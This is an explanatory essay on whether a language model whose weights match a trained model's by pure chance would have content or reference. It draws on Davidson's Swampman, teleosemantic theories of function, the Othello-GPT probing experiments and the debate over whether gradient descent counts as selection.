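# Swampman-style models: can weights without a training history mean anything?

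## What is a Swampman-style model?

A Swampman-style model is an artificial neural network whose weights equal those of a trained network by coincidence. Weights are the stored numbers that, together with the network's architecture, determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Nobody trained the Swampman-style model or copied it from anything. Philosophers use the case to test theories of content. The content of an internal state or a sentence is what it is about, and having content is what allows it to be accurate or inaccurate. The accidental model (the chance duplicate) gives the same answers as the model it matches (the trained original). If the original's answers are about the world and the duplicate's are about nothing, then content depends on something besides what a system does at present, and the obvious candidate is the system's past.

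The name comes from a thought experiment by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who imagined an accidental double of himself.

### Davidson's double

Davidson told the Swampman story in "Knowing One's Own Mind", his presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association in March 1986, published in 1987. *Retraction Watch*, a 2023 Language Log post, reprints the passage. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. His body is reduced to its elements, and the tree, entirely by coincidence, turns into a physical replica of him made of different molecules. Swampman walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and appears to greet them in English. Swampman then moves into Davidson's house and seems to write articles on radical interpretation (Davidson's term for working out from scratch what a speaker means), and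 nobody can tell the difference.

Davidson insisted that he and his replica differ. The replica cannot recognise his friends, since it never met them, and it cannot remember his house. It also does not mean what he means by "house", because it never learned the sound from houses or from people talking about them. Davidson said the sound therefore lacks the right meaning, or "any meaning at all". He concluded that the replica means nothing by its sounds and has no thoughts.

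Davidson's reason is that a person's words ultimately get their meaning from the situations in which the person learned them. Leclerc (2005), in *Davidson's Externalism and Swampman's Troublesome Biography*, cites Davidson's example of a word that refers to snakes because someone learned to apply it when snakes were present. People learn many words in other ways, but Davidson held that the directly learned ones connect the rest of the language to the world, and Swampman has learned no words this way.

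Part of this came from Hilary Putnam, who in 1975 described a planet, Twin Earth, where the stuff in the lakes passes for water but has a different chemical make-up. An Earthling and a physical double on Twin Earth, both ignorant of chemistry, would mean different substances by "water". Davidson makes Putnam's point without a second planet. He also goes further, claiming that Swampman means nothing by the word, while Putnam's twin only means something different by it. *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice*, which defends the view that Swampman has thoughts, objects to this extra step. It argues that a history of contact with one thing can override what a speaker is now disposed to say, but Swampman has no history that could override his dispositions.

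None of this requires a soul or anything else non-physical. Davidson compared meaning with sunburn. Two patches of skin can be in the same condition although only one is sunburnt, because a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. Leclerc rejects the comparison because he thinks skin is not relational in the way meaning is. He explains what Swampman lacks with the philosopher Roderick Chisholm's notion of a "rooted" property, which a thing can have at one time only if it also exists at some other time. Being divorced and taking a second holiday in the same town are examples. Leclerc also counts remembering one's father, recognising a friend and knowing the meaning of a word as rooted properties.

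Some items on that list are more disputed than others. "Remember" and "recognise" imply a past, so almost everyone can agree that Swampman does neither; even *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* concedes in a note that it could not recognise things. There is more dispute about "mean". Someone can accept that Swampman never learned the word "house" and still hold, as the American philosopher Jerry Fodor did, that it means house by the word because houses are what would prompt it to use it. Davidson himself did not think Swampman's lack of these abilities was permanent, adding that it "simply needs time" to acquire a causal history.

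Davidson may have come to regret the example, but the evidence is second-hand. In a note to *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson*, Read and Allesøe (2019) write that he "apparently expressed regret" over having invented Swampman. They refer the reader to Kathrin Glüer's 2011 introduction to his work, but give neither his words nor a date. The safest reading is that he grew tired of Swampman but kept the view it was meant to support, since in comments published in 2001, which Leclerc quotes, he still put a history of encounters with some of the things we speak about at the heart of his position.

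Ruth Millikan, an American philosopher who explains content through biological function, described such a double before Davidson did. In her 1984 version, molecules in random motion happen to form your exact physical double. Like Davidson, she denied that it had ideas, beliefs or intentions, but for a different reason. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), she explains that Davidson cared about the double's missing personal development, while she cared more about its missing evolutionary history. Richmond's *What really lives in the swamp?* (2025) lists an even earlier version, by Christopher Boorse, from 1976.

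Davidson and Millikan both used the example of a double to show how much history matters. *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* reports that many readers instead concluded that theories tying content to history must be mistaken, because Swampman plainly has thoughts. Richmond sets out the version of this argument aimed at teleosemantics, the family of theories (including Millikan's) on which a state's content depends on its function, which is usually fixed by past selection or learning. According to this argument, Swampman has representations but no history of selection, so representation cannot require such a history.

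### The same story for a language model

A large language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, puts the lists through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every possible next token. The weights used in this arithmetic stay the same from one prompt to the next. The intermediate numbers the model computes for a particular prompt are its activations. Questions about a model's "internal states" are mostly about activations or patterns in them, though the weights determine which activations a prompt produces.

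A model's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. During pre-training, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable in that context. During post-training, developers adjust the weights further, typically using sample instructions with good responses (instruction tuning) and pairs of responses in which human judges preferred one (preference tuning). The judges may look for helpfulness, harmlessness or factual accuracy.

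In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe a "Swamp LLM" case with two models. M1, the trained original, goes through pre-training and both kinds of post-training. M2, the chance duplicate, has never processed any training data, but its random starting weights happen to be exactly the same as M1's final weights.

Coelho Mollo and Millière follow Davidson in concluding that M2 lacks referential grounding, their term for whatever connects a representation to the thing it represents. M2 has no causal history with the world and no learning that could have given its states a function. They add a variant, "Lucky Pre-Training", in which M2 goes through pre-training, skips post-training, and by luck still ends up with M1's final weights. They allow this M2 at most the content that pre-training can supply. The variant is useful because it shows that the same weights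 can come from all, some or none of the training that normally produces them.

Machine-learning researchers have since taken up the scenario. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) use Swampman to ask whether content requires the right origin, or whether learning, design and a state's role in a system can provide it.

Read and Allesøe argue that Davidson's story undermines itself. Swampman appears in a different part of the swamp from Davidson, with a brain that still carries information about Davidson's posture and surroundings, so it would be confused from the start and people would soon notice. Read and Allesøe also doubt that a body that appears in an instant could match, even physically, one that has been living and moving through time. Whether or not these objections succeed against Swampman, they don't apply to M2, which makes it a cleaner case in this respect.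 A weight file records no posture and is not in motion. Two weight files are identical when all their corresponding numbers are equal, which anyone with both files can check. Identical files give the same output when run on the same software with the same prompt and the same random choices.

### Three questions about one answer

Suppose someone asks M1 and M2 for the capital of Australia, and both print "Canberra". A person who then asks "does M2 mean anything?" can easily have several questions in mind at once.

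One question is about content inside the network. While M2 computes its answer, does any pattern of activations represent Canberra or Australia, so that the pattern could be accurate or inaccurate about them? Another is about reference, the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. Does the word on the screen stand for the city? The last is about use. Can a reader find out from the screen what the capital of Australia is?

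Whether a system's words refer to anything is a separate question from whether its internal states represent anything. A photocopier has no internal state about Canberra, but a copied sentence about Canberra still refers to the city because a person wrote the original. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast language models with copiers. Most of what a language model prints is new, so it can't simply take its meaning from an earlier author. An insect, by contrast, might have an internal state that represents where food is but have no words. And if ants crawling over sand happen to trace a word, a passer-by can read it whether or not the marks refer to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare M2's output to the ants' tracks. They say people may give the output meaning, but it has none of its own.

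Use is the easiest of these to settle. M2 produces the same text as M1, so it gets the same capitals right and wrong, and a reader who relies on it will do equally well. Someone who knows only that M2's weights were drawn at random has no reason to trust its answers until they test the model or compare its weights with M1's. But the reader's lack of evidence does not show that the text is useless or that "Canberra" fails to refer.

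Davidson denied both that Swampman has thoughts and that his words mean anything. The question about M2 can be narrower. Coelho Mollo and Millière take no position on whether language models understand anything or have minds. They claim only that some of the models' states and outputs can be about the world. So someone who is sure that M1 has no thoughts can still ask whether it has contentful states that M2 lacks.

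### How unlikely is a chance duplicate?

A Swampman-style language model of ordinary size is so unlikely to arise by chance that nobody will ever encounter one. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has a weight file of 8 × 10^9 × 16 = 1.28 × 10^11 bits, or 16 gigabytes. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^(1.28 × 10^11) possible files, a number with about 38.5 billion digits. If every file is equally likely, the chance that one draw produces M1's file is 1 in 2^(1.28 × 10^11).

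More attempts do not help. A machine that had made a billion draws every second since the Big Bang would by now have made about 4 × 10^26 of them, or roughly 2^88. With that many draws one can expect about one file whose first 88 bits are correct, which comes to five and a half weights out of 8 billion. Nor does it help much to accept near misses. If only four of the sixteen bits in each weight made any difference to the model's behaviour, the exponent would fall from 128 billion to 32 billion. (Real starting weights come from a narrow range around zero, so the exact exponent for an actual training run would differ, but the conclusion would not.)

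Very small networks are another story. Consider a single threshold unit, the simplest kind of artificial neuron, with two inputs x1 and x2 that are each 0 or 1. It has two weights, w1 and w2, and a third adjustable number b, the bias, which counts as a weight here. The unit fires when

w1x1 + w2x2 + b > 0.

Now draw w1, w2 and b at random, each either +1 or −1. There are eight equally likely results.

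| w1, w2, b | Input pairs (x1, x2) that make the unit fire | What the unit computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | all four | always on |
| 1, 1, −1 | (1, 1) | AND |
| 1, −1, 1 | (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) | off only when x2 alone is 1 |
| −1, 1, 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | off only when x1 alone is 1 |
| −1, −1, 1 | (0, 0) | on only when both inputs are 0 |
| 1, −1, −1 | none | always off |
| −1, 1, −1 | none | always off |
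| −1, −1, −1 | none | always off |

Exactly one draw gives AND, the function that is on only when both inputs are on. With weights 1, 1 and −1, the sum is −1 when neither input is on, 0 when one is, and 1 when both are, so it is greater than zero only when both are on. Out of eight thousand units drawn this way, about a thousand should compute AND.

Training can produce the same unit. A unit that starts at 1, 1, 1 fires on all four input pairs, so it makes three mistakes if the target is AND. A simple training program tries flipping each sign on its own and keeps the change that leaves the fewest mistakes. Changing w1 or w2 leaves two mistakes, and changing b leaves none, so the program sets b to −1 and stops. The trained unit now has the same three numbers as a lucky random one, and inspecting those numbers can't show which unit was trained. The trained unit's b is −1 because that value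 removed three mistakes, while the random unit got the same value by chance.

The example is a weak test of content because the zeros and ones stand for nothing until someone connects the inputs to, say, a door sensor and a seat-belt sensor. It does show that the likelihood of chance duplication depends on the number of weights. With n one-bit weights, a random draw matches a given setting once in 2^n times on average, which is one in eight for three weights and about one in a million for twenty. A model that can hold a conversation has far too many weights for a match to happen in practice.

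### Chance matches, copies and models that learn from models

Many other existing models also lack, or seem to lack, the usual training history, and they are easy to confuse with chance duplicates. Davidson's story encourages this confusion. As Gregory Kusnick pointed out in a comment under the Language Log post, if one body vanishes at the moment an exact replica appears, the two events seem connected, even though Davidson says they are a coincidence. A reader who imagines the lightning transferring Davidson's pattern to the tree is imagining a copy, and may credit Swampman with thoughts for that reason.

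| Case | Weights equal to the original's? | Where the weights came from | Training of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance match | yes | a random draw | none |
| File copy | yes | the original's file, bit by bit | none after copying; the original's training explains every number |
| Distillation | normally no | training to reproduce a teacher model's outputs | yes |
| Training on generated data | normally no | training on material from a model, a program or self-play | yes |

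A copy and a chance duplicate differ in whether their weights depend on M1's training. If M1 had been trained on other data, a file copied from it would contain different numbers, while the chance duplicate would be unchanged and would no longer match M1. A copy therefore depends on the original's training even though it was never trained itself. Whether that dependence is enough to transfer content to the copy is a separate question from whether a chance duplicate has any content.

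In distillation, a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs, often the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The student usually has different weights from the teacher and is often smaller. It has been through a real training process, with errors and corrections, but those errors were measured against the teacher's behaviour. If the teacher assigns a high probability to the wrong capital of Australia, a student that does the same counts as correct.

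Models trained on generated data have a wider range of histories. The data may be text from another language model, in which case the new model's history includes whatever that model was trained on. When the text comes from a stronger model that the developers want to imitate, this practice overlaps with distillation. The data may also be arithmetic problems and solutions written by a program. In self-play, a model learns a game such as chess by playing against itself, and the rules of the game determine who wins. This can be done without any human-written text, but every weight still gets its value from a long record of wins and losses, which M2 does not have.

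## Why do selection-based theories say a chance duplicate represents nothing?

Selection-based theories say a chance duplicate represents nothing because of how they explain error. Anything that can represent can also misrepresent, as when a person mistakes a coat on a chair for an intruder. According to teleosemantics, a state can be wrong only if it has a job that it can fail to do, and it gets that job from past selection or learning. The chance duplicate M2 has no such past, so on this view its states have no such job and represent nothing. The argument for including history starts with the failure of a simpler theory that ignores it.

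### Why correlation cannot explain error

The simpler theory, that a state represents whatever causes it, cannot account for mistakes. On this theory, if dogs regularly cause a certain brain state, the state is about dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a fox at an odd angle or in poor light, which may cause the same state. We would naturally say the person has mistaken a fox for a dog. But on the simpler theory, the state is about dogs or foxes, so it is accurate when a fox is present. Every apparent mistake adds to what the state is about. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in "dog or fox".

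Counting only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view, doesn't fully repair the theory. In good light, the image of the dog on the retina causes the brain state as reliably as the dog does, so the state might be about retinal images. It might also be about dogs-in-good-light. Even if it is about dogs when the light is good, the theory gives no reason for it to keep that content in bad light, which is when people tend to make the mistakes that need explaining.

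The problem carries over to language models. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activations, F, in M1 that appears when a prompt describes Canberra and makes "Canberra" a more probable next token. F also appears for some descriptions of Brasília, another planned inland capital. F might represent Canberra, in which case its appearance for Brasília is an error. It might represent either city, in which case there is no error. Or it could represent a mixture of words such as "planned", "inland" and "capital", rather than a city. Better measurements of when F appears won't settle which interpretation is right, because all three fit the same measurements.

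Landau and Keren press this point against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that large models converge on a representation of one underlying reality. The evidence is that larger models are more alike in which inputs they treat as similar. Landau and Keren reply that this likeness doesn't settle what the models represent. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who proved that accidental correlations between activations and outside properties multiply as models grow, and found that many of the reported similarities disappeared after correcting for this.

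M2 also has pattern F, and it appears for exactly the same prompts. Someone who looked only at correlations between prompts and activations would have to treat M1 and M2 alike, and could not say when either was wrong.

### How past selection supplies a standard

Teleosemantics picks out, from everything a state correlates with or causes, whatever explains why the state is there. Its central notion is the selected-effects function, which is the effect of a trait that explains, through past selection, why the trait exists or persists. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive, so only the pumping is the heart's function.

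In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that X has the function Z if X results in Z and X is there because it results in Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a counterexample that Wright came to accept. A man grips an electrified pole, and the current stops him from letting go. His grip lets the current through and persists because it does so, but nobody would call letting the current through the function of his grip. Later definitions therefore require selection. Under Karen Neander's 1991 definition, the function of an organism's part is to do whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors reproduce and so caused natural selection to favour the genes behind it.

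On such a definition, a thing's function can differ from what it can do. A pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why doctors can call it defective. A thing may also be able to do everything its twin does and yet have no function, if it was not selected for doing so.

The single artificial neuron from the previous section shows this on a small scale. Training set the trained unit's bias to −1 because that value removed its mistakes, so the bias has the function of keeping the unit off unless both inputs are on. If a memory fault changes the bias to 1 and the unit starts firing on everything, the bias is failing to perform that function. The unit that drew the same three numbers at random would behave the same way after the same fault, but its bias was never −1 for a reason, so the change is not a malfunction.

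Philosophers usually explain how functions give rise to content with the example of a frog catching flies. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, builds on Millikan's distinction between the producer of a signal and its consumer, which is whatever responds to the signal. Suppose the consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the consumer's purpose is to bring about E. Then R represents C, the condition under which B brings about E. In the frog, visual cells fire (R), the tongue snaps (B), and the purpose of the system is to catch a fly (E). A snap catches a fly only if a fly is there (C), so the firing represents a fly. If an airgun pellet sets off the cells, the firing still represents a fly, and so misrepresents what is there.

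A state can represent something even if it is wrong most of the time. Papineau imagines monkeys that usually give their eagle alarm when they see a cloud or an aeroplane. The call still means "eagle" because the response to it, looking up, helps them only when there is an eagle.

Fodor objected that selection cannot settle whether the signal that guides a frog's tongue represents flies or small, dark, moving things, since a healthy frog snaps at both. Papineau replies that a frog gains nothing by catching a speck of dirt. But a frog also gains nothing from a fly it fails to digest, so perhaps the signal represents food, or even a chance to reproduce. Papineau answers this with Neander's idea that the specific function of each part of an organism is the most immediate effect that part is there to produce. If the frog catches a fly but cannot swallow it, the swallowing mechanism has failed,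 but the system that controls the tongue has done its job. The signal therefore represents flies.

Neander held instead that a perceptual state represents whatever it has the function of responding to, as Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. Selection favoured toads with cells that respond to small, dark, moving things, so that is what the cells represent. On this view, a toad that snaps at a pellet is unlucky in its surroundings but has not misrepresented anything.

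Writers on AI most often cite Nicholas Shea's 2018 version of the theory on this question. Shea asks what information a system exploits and how exploiting it contributes to the system's success. As Landau and Keren describe his account, functions can come from evolution, but also from learning, design or stabilisation, in which a state or behaviour persists because of its past successful results. This matters for language models because they have no biological ancestors.

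The disagreement about the frog reappears with pattern F. Assume that F persisted in M1 because raising the probability of "Canberra" led to good results. Millikan and Papineau would ask what must be true for "Canberra" to be a good output. If the answer is that the prompt describes Canberra, then F is wrong when it appears for a prompt describing Brasília. Neander would ask what F was selected to respond to. That might be the words "planned", "inland" and "capital", in which case F is accurate whenever those words appear. These philosophers would assign F different contents, but all of them would need to know F's history to assign any.

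### Two conditions for a language model

Coelho Mollo and Millière combine these ideas into two requirements for referential grounding. The informational condition requires a state to carry information about something in the world through a causal connection, and the system to use the state because it carries that information. The selection condition requires the state to be present or persist because it carried that information. Information alone is not enough, since smoke carries information about fire but cannot misrepresent it.

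A model that has only processed text has never encountered a city, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in a later post for the Brains Blog that an indirect connection is enough. People who live in the world wrote the text, and humans also learn about quarks and ancient cities from books and diagrams. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a language model depends on such intermediaries for everything, which makes it substantially different from any animal.

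Coelho Mollo and Millière argue mainly from post-training that language models can meet the selection condition. When judges in preference tuning reward factual accuracy, internal states that carry information about the facts help produce the favoured answers. Tuning preserves those states for that reason, so tracking the facts becomes their function. A model that often invents facts can still meet the condition, since a state can have a function that it performs badly. Coelho Mollo and Millière think helpfulness and harmlessness also depend on how things are outside the text, but they regard factual accuracy as the clearest case.

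The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that post-training is a marginal procedure. He argued that models are already impressive before it, so it would be odd if they had no content until then. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressiveness is irrelevant, because simple animals have contentful states and a complicated system might have none. That seems right, but if pre-training built most of M1's states, it's not obvious how a short later phase gives them a new function.

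Penguins' flippers evolved from limbs used for flight but no longer have that function, so some philosophers hold that only recent selection determines a trait's function. By the same reasoning, a state built in pre-training could acquire the function of tracking facts if post-training kept it for doing so, but only if the state affected the answers that judges compared. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a similar limit and restrict their claim to areas where preference tuning emphasised accuracy. Post-training therefore probably supplies content in some areas but not others.

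They also argue, "more tentatively", that pre-training can sometimes be enough. Its explicit target is only the next token, but there are far more ways to describe situations than there are situations, and a model has limited room to memorise sentences. It can often predict text more efficiently by working out the situation the text describes and deriving the likely words from that. Training then favours states that track the situation, because they improve prediction. Goldstein and Levinstein make the same argument about physics textbooks, where a system with some grasp of physics can predict the next words more easily.

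### The Othello experiments

The best evidence for the argument from pre-training comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over. The legal moves depend on the current state of the board, which a list of past moves does not directly give because a disc may change colour many times.

In 2022 Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves such as F5, D6, C3, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the model learned to assign high probability to legal moves, although there are too many possible games for it to have memorised them. Every game begins with one of four moves. In one test, the researchers chose one of the four and left every game that began with it out of the training data, and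 the model did equally well on those games.

Li and colleagues then checked whether the model's activations encoded the board. They trained separate classifiers, called probes, to guess from the activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, or about one square per board.

That result alone does not show that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board. The activations might only preserve the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules of Othello and used them to reconstruct the board. To test this, the researchers changed the activations that the probe decoded as, say, a black disc on a certain square so that they corresponded to a white one, and let the model continue. Its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which should have been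 hard for a model that had learned only sequences of moves.

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found that the model encodes the board relative to the player whose turn it is. Particular directions in its activation space (the space of possible lists of activation numbers) correspond to "Mine", "Yours" and "Empty". When Nanda and colleagues flipped a square from "Yours" to "Mine", the model's predictions again changed to match the new board, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière.

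These experiments are strong evidence that Othello-GPT's states carry information about the board and that later steps of the computation use it. They are less direct evidence that the states meet the selection condition. Coelho Mollo and Millière infer that the board states emerged because they made the model better at predicting legal moves. This is plausible, because it's hard to see why else a model trained only on moves would carry accurate information about the board. But the probes and interventions were run on the finished model, so they don't show how training produced it.

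It is also unclear how far findings about Othello apply to text in general. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar that allows some moves and forbids others, so tracking a board may fall well short of representing physical things. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly note that a game has fixed pieces and exact rules, and they expect pre-training on ordinary text to produce content about the world only in limited areas.

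A chance duplicate of Othello-GPT would give the same result in every experiment in this line of research. The same probes would be wrong on the same 1.7% of squares, and flipping a disc would change its predicted moves in the same way. If the trained network represents the board and the duplicate does not, the difference must come from the part of the argument that the experiments don't test.

### From no history to no errors

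Coelho Mollo and Millière's verdict on M2 follows from their two conditions, but the conditions do unequal amounts of work.

The informational condition concerns how M2's states are connected to the world. If Australia had chosen Melbourne as its capital, people would have written different books, M1 would have trained on different text, and it would presumably answer "Melbourne". M2 would still answer "Canberra", because nothing about Australia influenced its weights. M2's answers about Australia are correct only by coincidence, so its weights carry no information about the country.

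However, M2 can carry information about its prompt. If someone types the moves of a real game of Othello into M2, the resulting activations depend on those moves, and through them on the game. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the duplicate lacks informational connections "at least at the moment of creation". They need that qualification because M2 gains such a connection with its first prompt. If M2 lacked nothing else, it would be without content only until then.

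The selection condition is harder to meet. None of M2's weights has its value because of anything that the value did. No wrong answer ever led to a correction, and no state persisted because it had been useful. M2 therefore has no selected-effects functions, and using it once does not create any. (Shea and Coelho Mollo and Millière do allow such a system to gain content later if it starts to learn from results.)

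Without functions, M2's states can neither succeed nor fail. Suppose M1 and M2 are both given an awkwardly worded question about the capital of Australia, and both print "Sydney". In M1, a state that training kept because it helped produce true answers has contributed to a false one, so it has failed to perform its function. M2 prints the same false sentence, at least as an English speaker would read it, but no state in M2 had the function of producing a true one. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that there is "no objective basis" for calling some of M2's outputs correct and others incorrect. Since a state that cannot misrepresent does not represent, M2 represents nothing.

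M1 does not supply the missing standard for judging M2's false answers as errors, even though M2 computes what M1 computes and M1 is meant to give true answers. M2's weights, unlike a copy's, do not depend on M1. The same weights might also have come from training with some other aim, in which case different outputs would count as mistakes.

The argument is valid, but its most vulnerable premise is that only history can give a state a function. Some philosophers derive functions from what a system does now. They can reject the conclusion that a chance duplicate represents nothing and still explain error as a failure of function.

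### The same weights with a different history

In the "Lucky Pre-Training" variant, a model reaches M1's final weights through pre-training alone. The lucky model has been trained, so it cannot be dismissed as a product of pure chance, and the case tests whether the kind of training matters. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the model's content to what pre-training can supply. On their view, states that preference tuning grounds in M1 are ungrounded in the lucky model, even though the two models have the same weights.

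Suppose a prompt imitates a badly edited quiz site that usually gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, and both models answer "Canberra". M1's answer is a success by the standard of true answers, which post-training introduced. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the text that actually comes next, which on that site is usually "Sydney", so the lucky model's identical answer is a mistake by that standard.

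The single artificial neuron lets us check this kind of case completely. The unit again starts with its weights and bias all at 1, so it always fires, and the same simple training program adjusts it. This time the target is a unit that fires only when its two inputs are equal. The starting unit makes two mistakes, and flipping either weight or the bias leaves one. If the program settles the tie by flipping the bias, the unit ends up at 1, 1 and −1, the same numbers as the unit trained to compute AND. Any further flip would raise the mistakes to two, so the program stops.

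| Where the numbers 1, 1, −1 came from | Output when both inputs are off | Is the output an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Training towards AND | off | no |
| Training towards "inputs are equal" | off | yes, the one mistake training could not remove |
| A random draw | off | no fact of the matter |

One mistake remains because no single threshold unit can compute "inputs are equal". The three units are internally identical, but according to selection-based theories, they differ in what counts as an error. On these theories, then, two trained models with identical weights can differ in content because of their histories, just as a model with content can differ from one with none.

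### Does gradient descent count as selection?

All of this assumes that training is a kind of selection. The program that trained the small unit did select, since it tried several changes and kept the best. Language models instead learn by gradient descent, which calculates for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

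Take a model with one weight w, an input of 1 and a desired output of 1. The output is w, and the error is (1 − w)². At w = 0 the error is 1 and its slope is −2, so increasing w reduces the error. With a step size of 0.25, w moves to 0.5, where the error is 0.25, and then to 0.75, where the error is 0.0625. As w approaches 1, the slope approaches zero, and so do the changes in w. Training adjusts this one model throughout, without creating and eliminating competitors such as a model with w = 0.3.

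Mutations in natural selection are random, while gradient descent changes weights in a useful direction. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this difference is irrelevant to teleosemantics, because both processes establish a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. They are convincing on this point. A function depends on why a trait persisted, so it shouldn't matter whether the trait first appeared at random.

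The lack of rivals is a more serious difference. Neander's definition mentions ancestors, reproduction and genes, and gradient descent on a single model involves none of these. But she wrote it for physiology, and other teleosemantic theories have long accepted different sources of function. Millikan included the selection of cultural items, Papineau included learning, and Fred Dretske relied on the conditioning of an individual animal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Justin Garson proposed in 2011 that selection requires only differential retention, meaning that some items stay and others go because of their effects, even if nothing copies itself. Garson was thinking of connections between brain cells.

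Gradient descent comes close to Garson's description, because the effect of w on the error explains both each change in w and why w stays near 1 once it gets there. A philosopher who insists on competing variants can still refuse to call this selection, but much individual learning in animals might fail the same test. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) rejects Coelho Mollo and Millière's conclusion but grants that training involves genuine selection, and asks "selection against what?"

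### What does training select for?

The question is difficult because, on Papineau's formula, what a pattern represents depends on the end E. Let R be pattern F and let B be raising the probability of "Canberra". In pre-training, E is a good prediction of the next token. Raising the probability of "Canberra" achieves that end if "Canberra" tends to follow such text, so F represents a fact about which words occur together. In preference tuning, E might be the judge's approval. Printing "Canberra" wins approval if the judge believes that Canberra is the capital, so F represents something about what people believe. F is about the city only if we take E to be a true answer.

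*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, attributes the first two of these contents to language models. It argues that the activations of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the human beliefs expressed in text and in people's judgements of a model's outputs. On this account, a trained model represents something other than the world that the text describes.

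Whether F's function is to track the truth or to track what judges believe matters when the judges are wrong. Suppose most of them believe that Sydney is Australia's capital and reward the model for saying so. Training has then corrupted F if its function is the first, but has worked perfectly if its function is the second. Coelho Mollo and Millière can point out that developers ask judges to reward accuracy, and that judges can look things up. But an instruction to reward accuracy affects the weights only through the judgements that people actually make. Where those judgements are nearly always true, both functions explain equally well why F persisted. Selection history does not obviously favour either one, so the disjunction problem arises again at the level of functions.

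Goldstein and Levinstein's idea that tracking the world is a means to prediction offers one solution. A function can have stages, as when the heart circulates oxygen by pumping blood. Similarly, F might help to predict text by tracking a city. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) defends a related position. It argues that the main obstacle to content about the world is that these models are confined to text, and that a structural similarity between a model's internals and a real domain is not enough to overcome this. But if the model exploits the similarity, and this explains its success at a task, it might have content about the world. Othello-GPT is the most convincing example, because the board explains the legal moves and the interventions show that the model uses it. The same would have to be established separately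 for cities and for dogs.

Cojocariu goes further and doubts that selection through text can connect a model to the world at all. A frog that snaps at pellets goes hungry. Its states are about the same world that determines whether it eats, and the frog that has those states is the one that survives or dies. A language model's states are tested by whether they help produce suitable language. Human judges have contact with the world, but the model receives only a number from them that scores a piece of text. Cojocariu concludes that the model "borrows its world-connection from the raters".

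He adds a distinction between ancestry and coupling. Fires are among the remote causes of a model's weights, because people who had encountered fires wrote about them. But no fire controls a language model's states the way a fly controls the frog's cells, which respond as the fly moves and stop firing when it leaves. Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars who have brought a language model from Earth. The settlers soon use "outside" and "heavy" differently because the air pressure is lethal and gravity is weak, but the model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars.

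The Mars example is less damaging than it looks. A frog in a tank of moving pellets would also keep snapping, and teleosemanticists would say that its states misrepresent the pellets as flies. Failing to adjust to new surroundings is a familiar way of being wrong, and only something with content can be wrong. The point about borrowing also needs more support. Breeders of homing pigeons choose which birds reproduce by a standard that serves the breeders' purposes, but the pigeons' sense of direction is still about home. Part of Cojocariu's objection still holds, because a pigeon has to fly home to pass the breeders' test, while a language model passes by producing text that a judge accepts.

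The objection has less force against models that act, because their training can test more than text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's later post describes robots trained on images, language and records of movement, in which some internal states persist because they help the robot change its surroundings as intended.

Wu (2026) raises a more general doubt in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*. Teleosemantics explains which content a state has once an organised system already uses that state as a guide, and Wu thinks it is unclear whether language models ever became such systems. The Othello interventions answer part of this doubt, since later layers respond appropriately to the edited board. But Wu also requires that the system's own organisation register a mistake as a failure, and a finished model with fixed weights may well not do this.

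What M2 lacks depends on which view of M1 is correct. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, M1 has states about Canberra and M2 has none, even though their weights are the same. If *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* is right, M1's states are about word statistics and people's beliefs, and neither model has content about the city. M2 also lacks content about words and beliefs, because nothing selected its states for tracking them. If Cojocariu is right, neither model has referential grounding, and the difference between them is that people who had been to Canberra are among the remote causes of M1's weights but not M2's.

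## Would the duplicate's words refer to anything?

Most philosophers who think a trained model's words can refer would have to deny that the chance duplicate's words do. They explain what a word refers to by how people used it before, and M2's words do not come from anyone's earlier use. This question is separate from whether a model's activations represent anything, because its words might refer, as the words on a photocopy do, even if nothing inside the machine represents the world.

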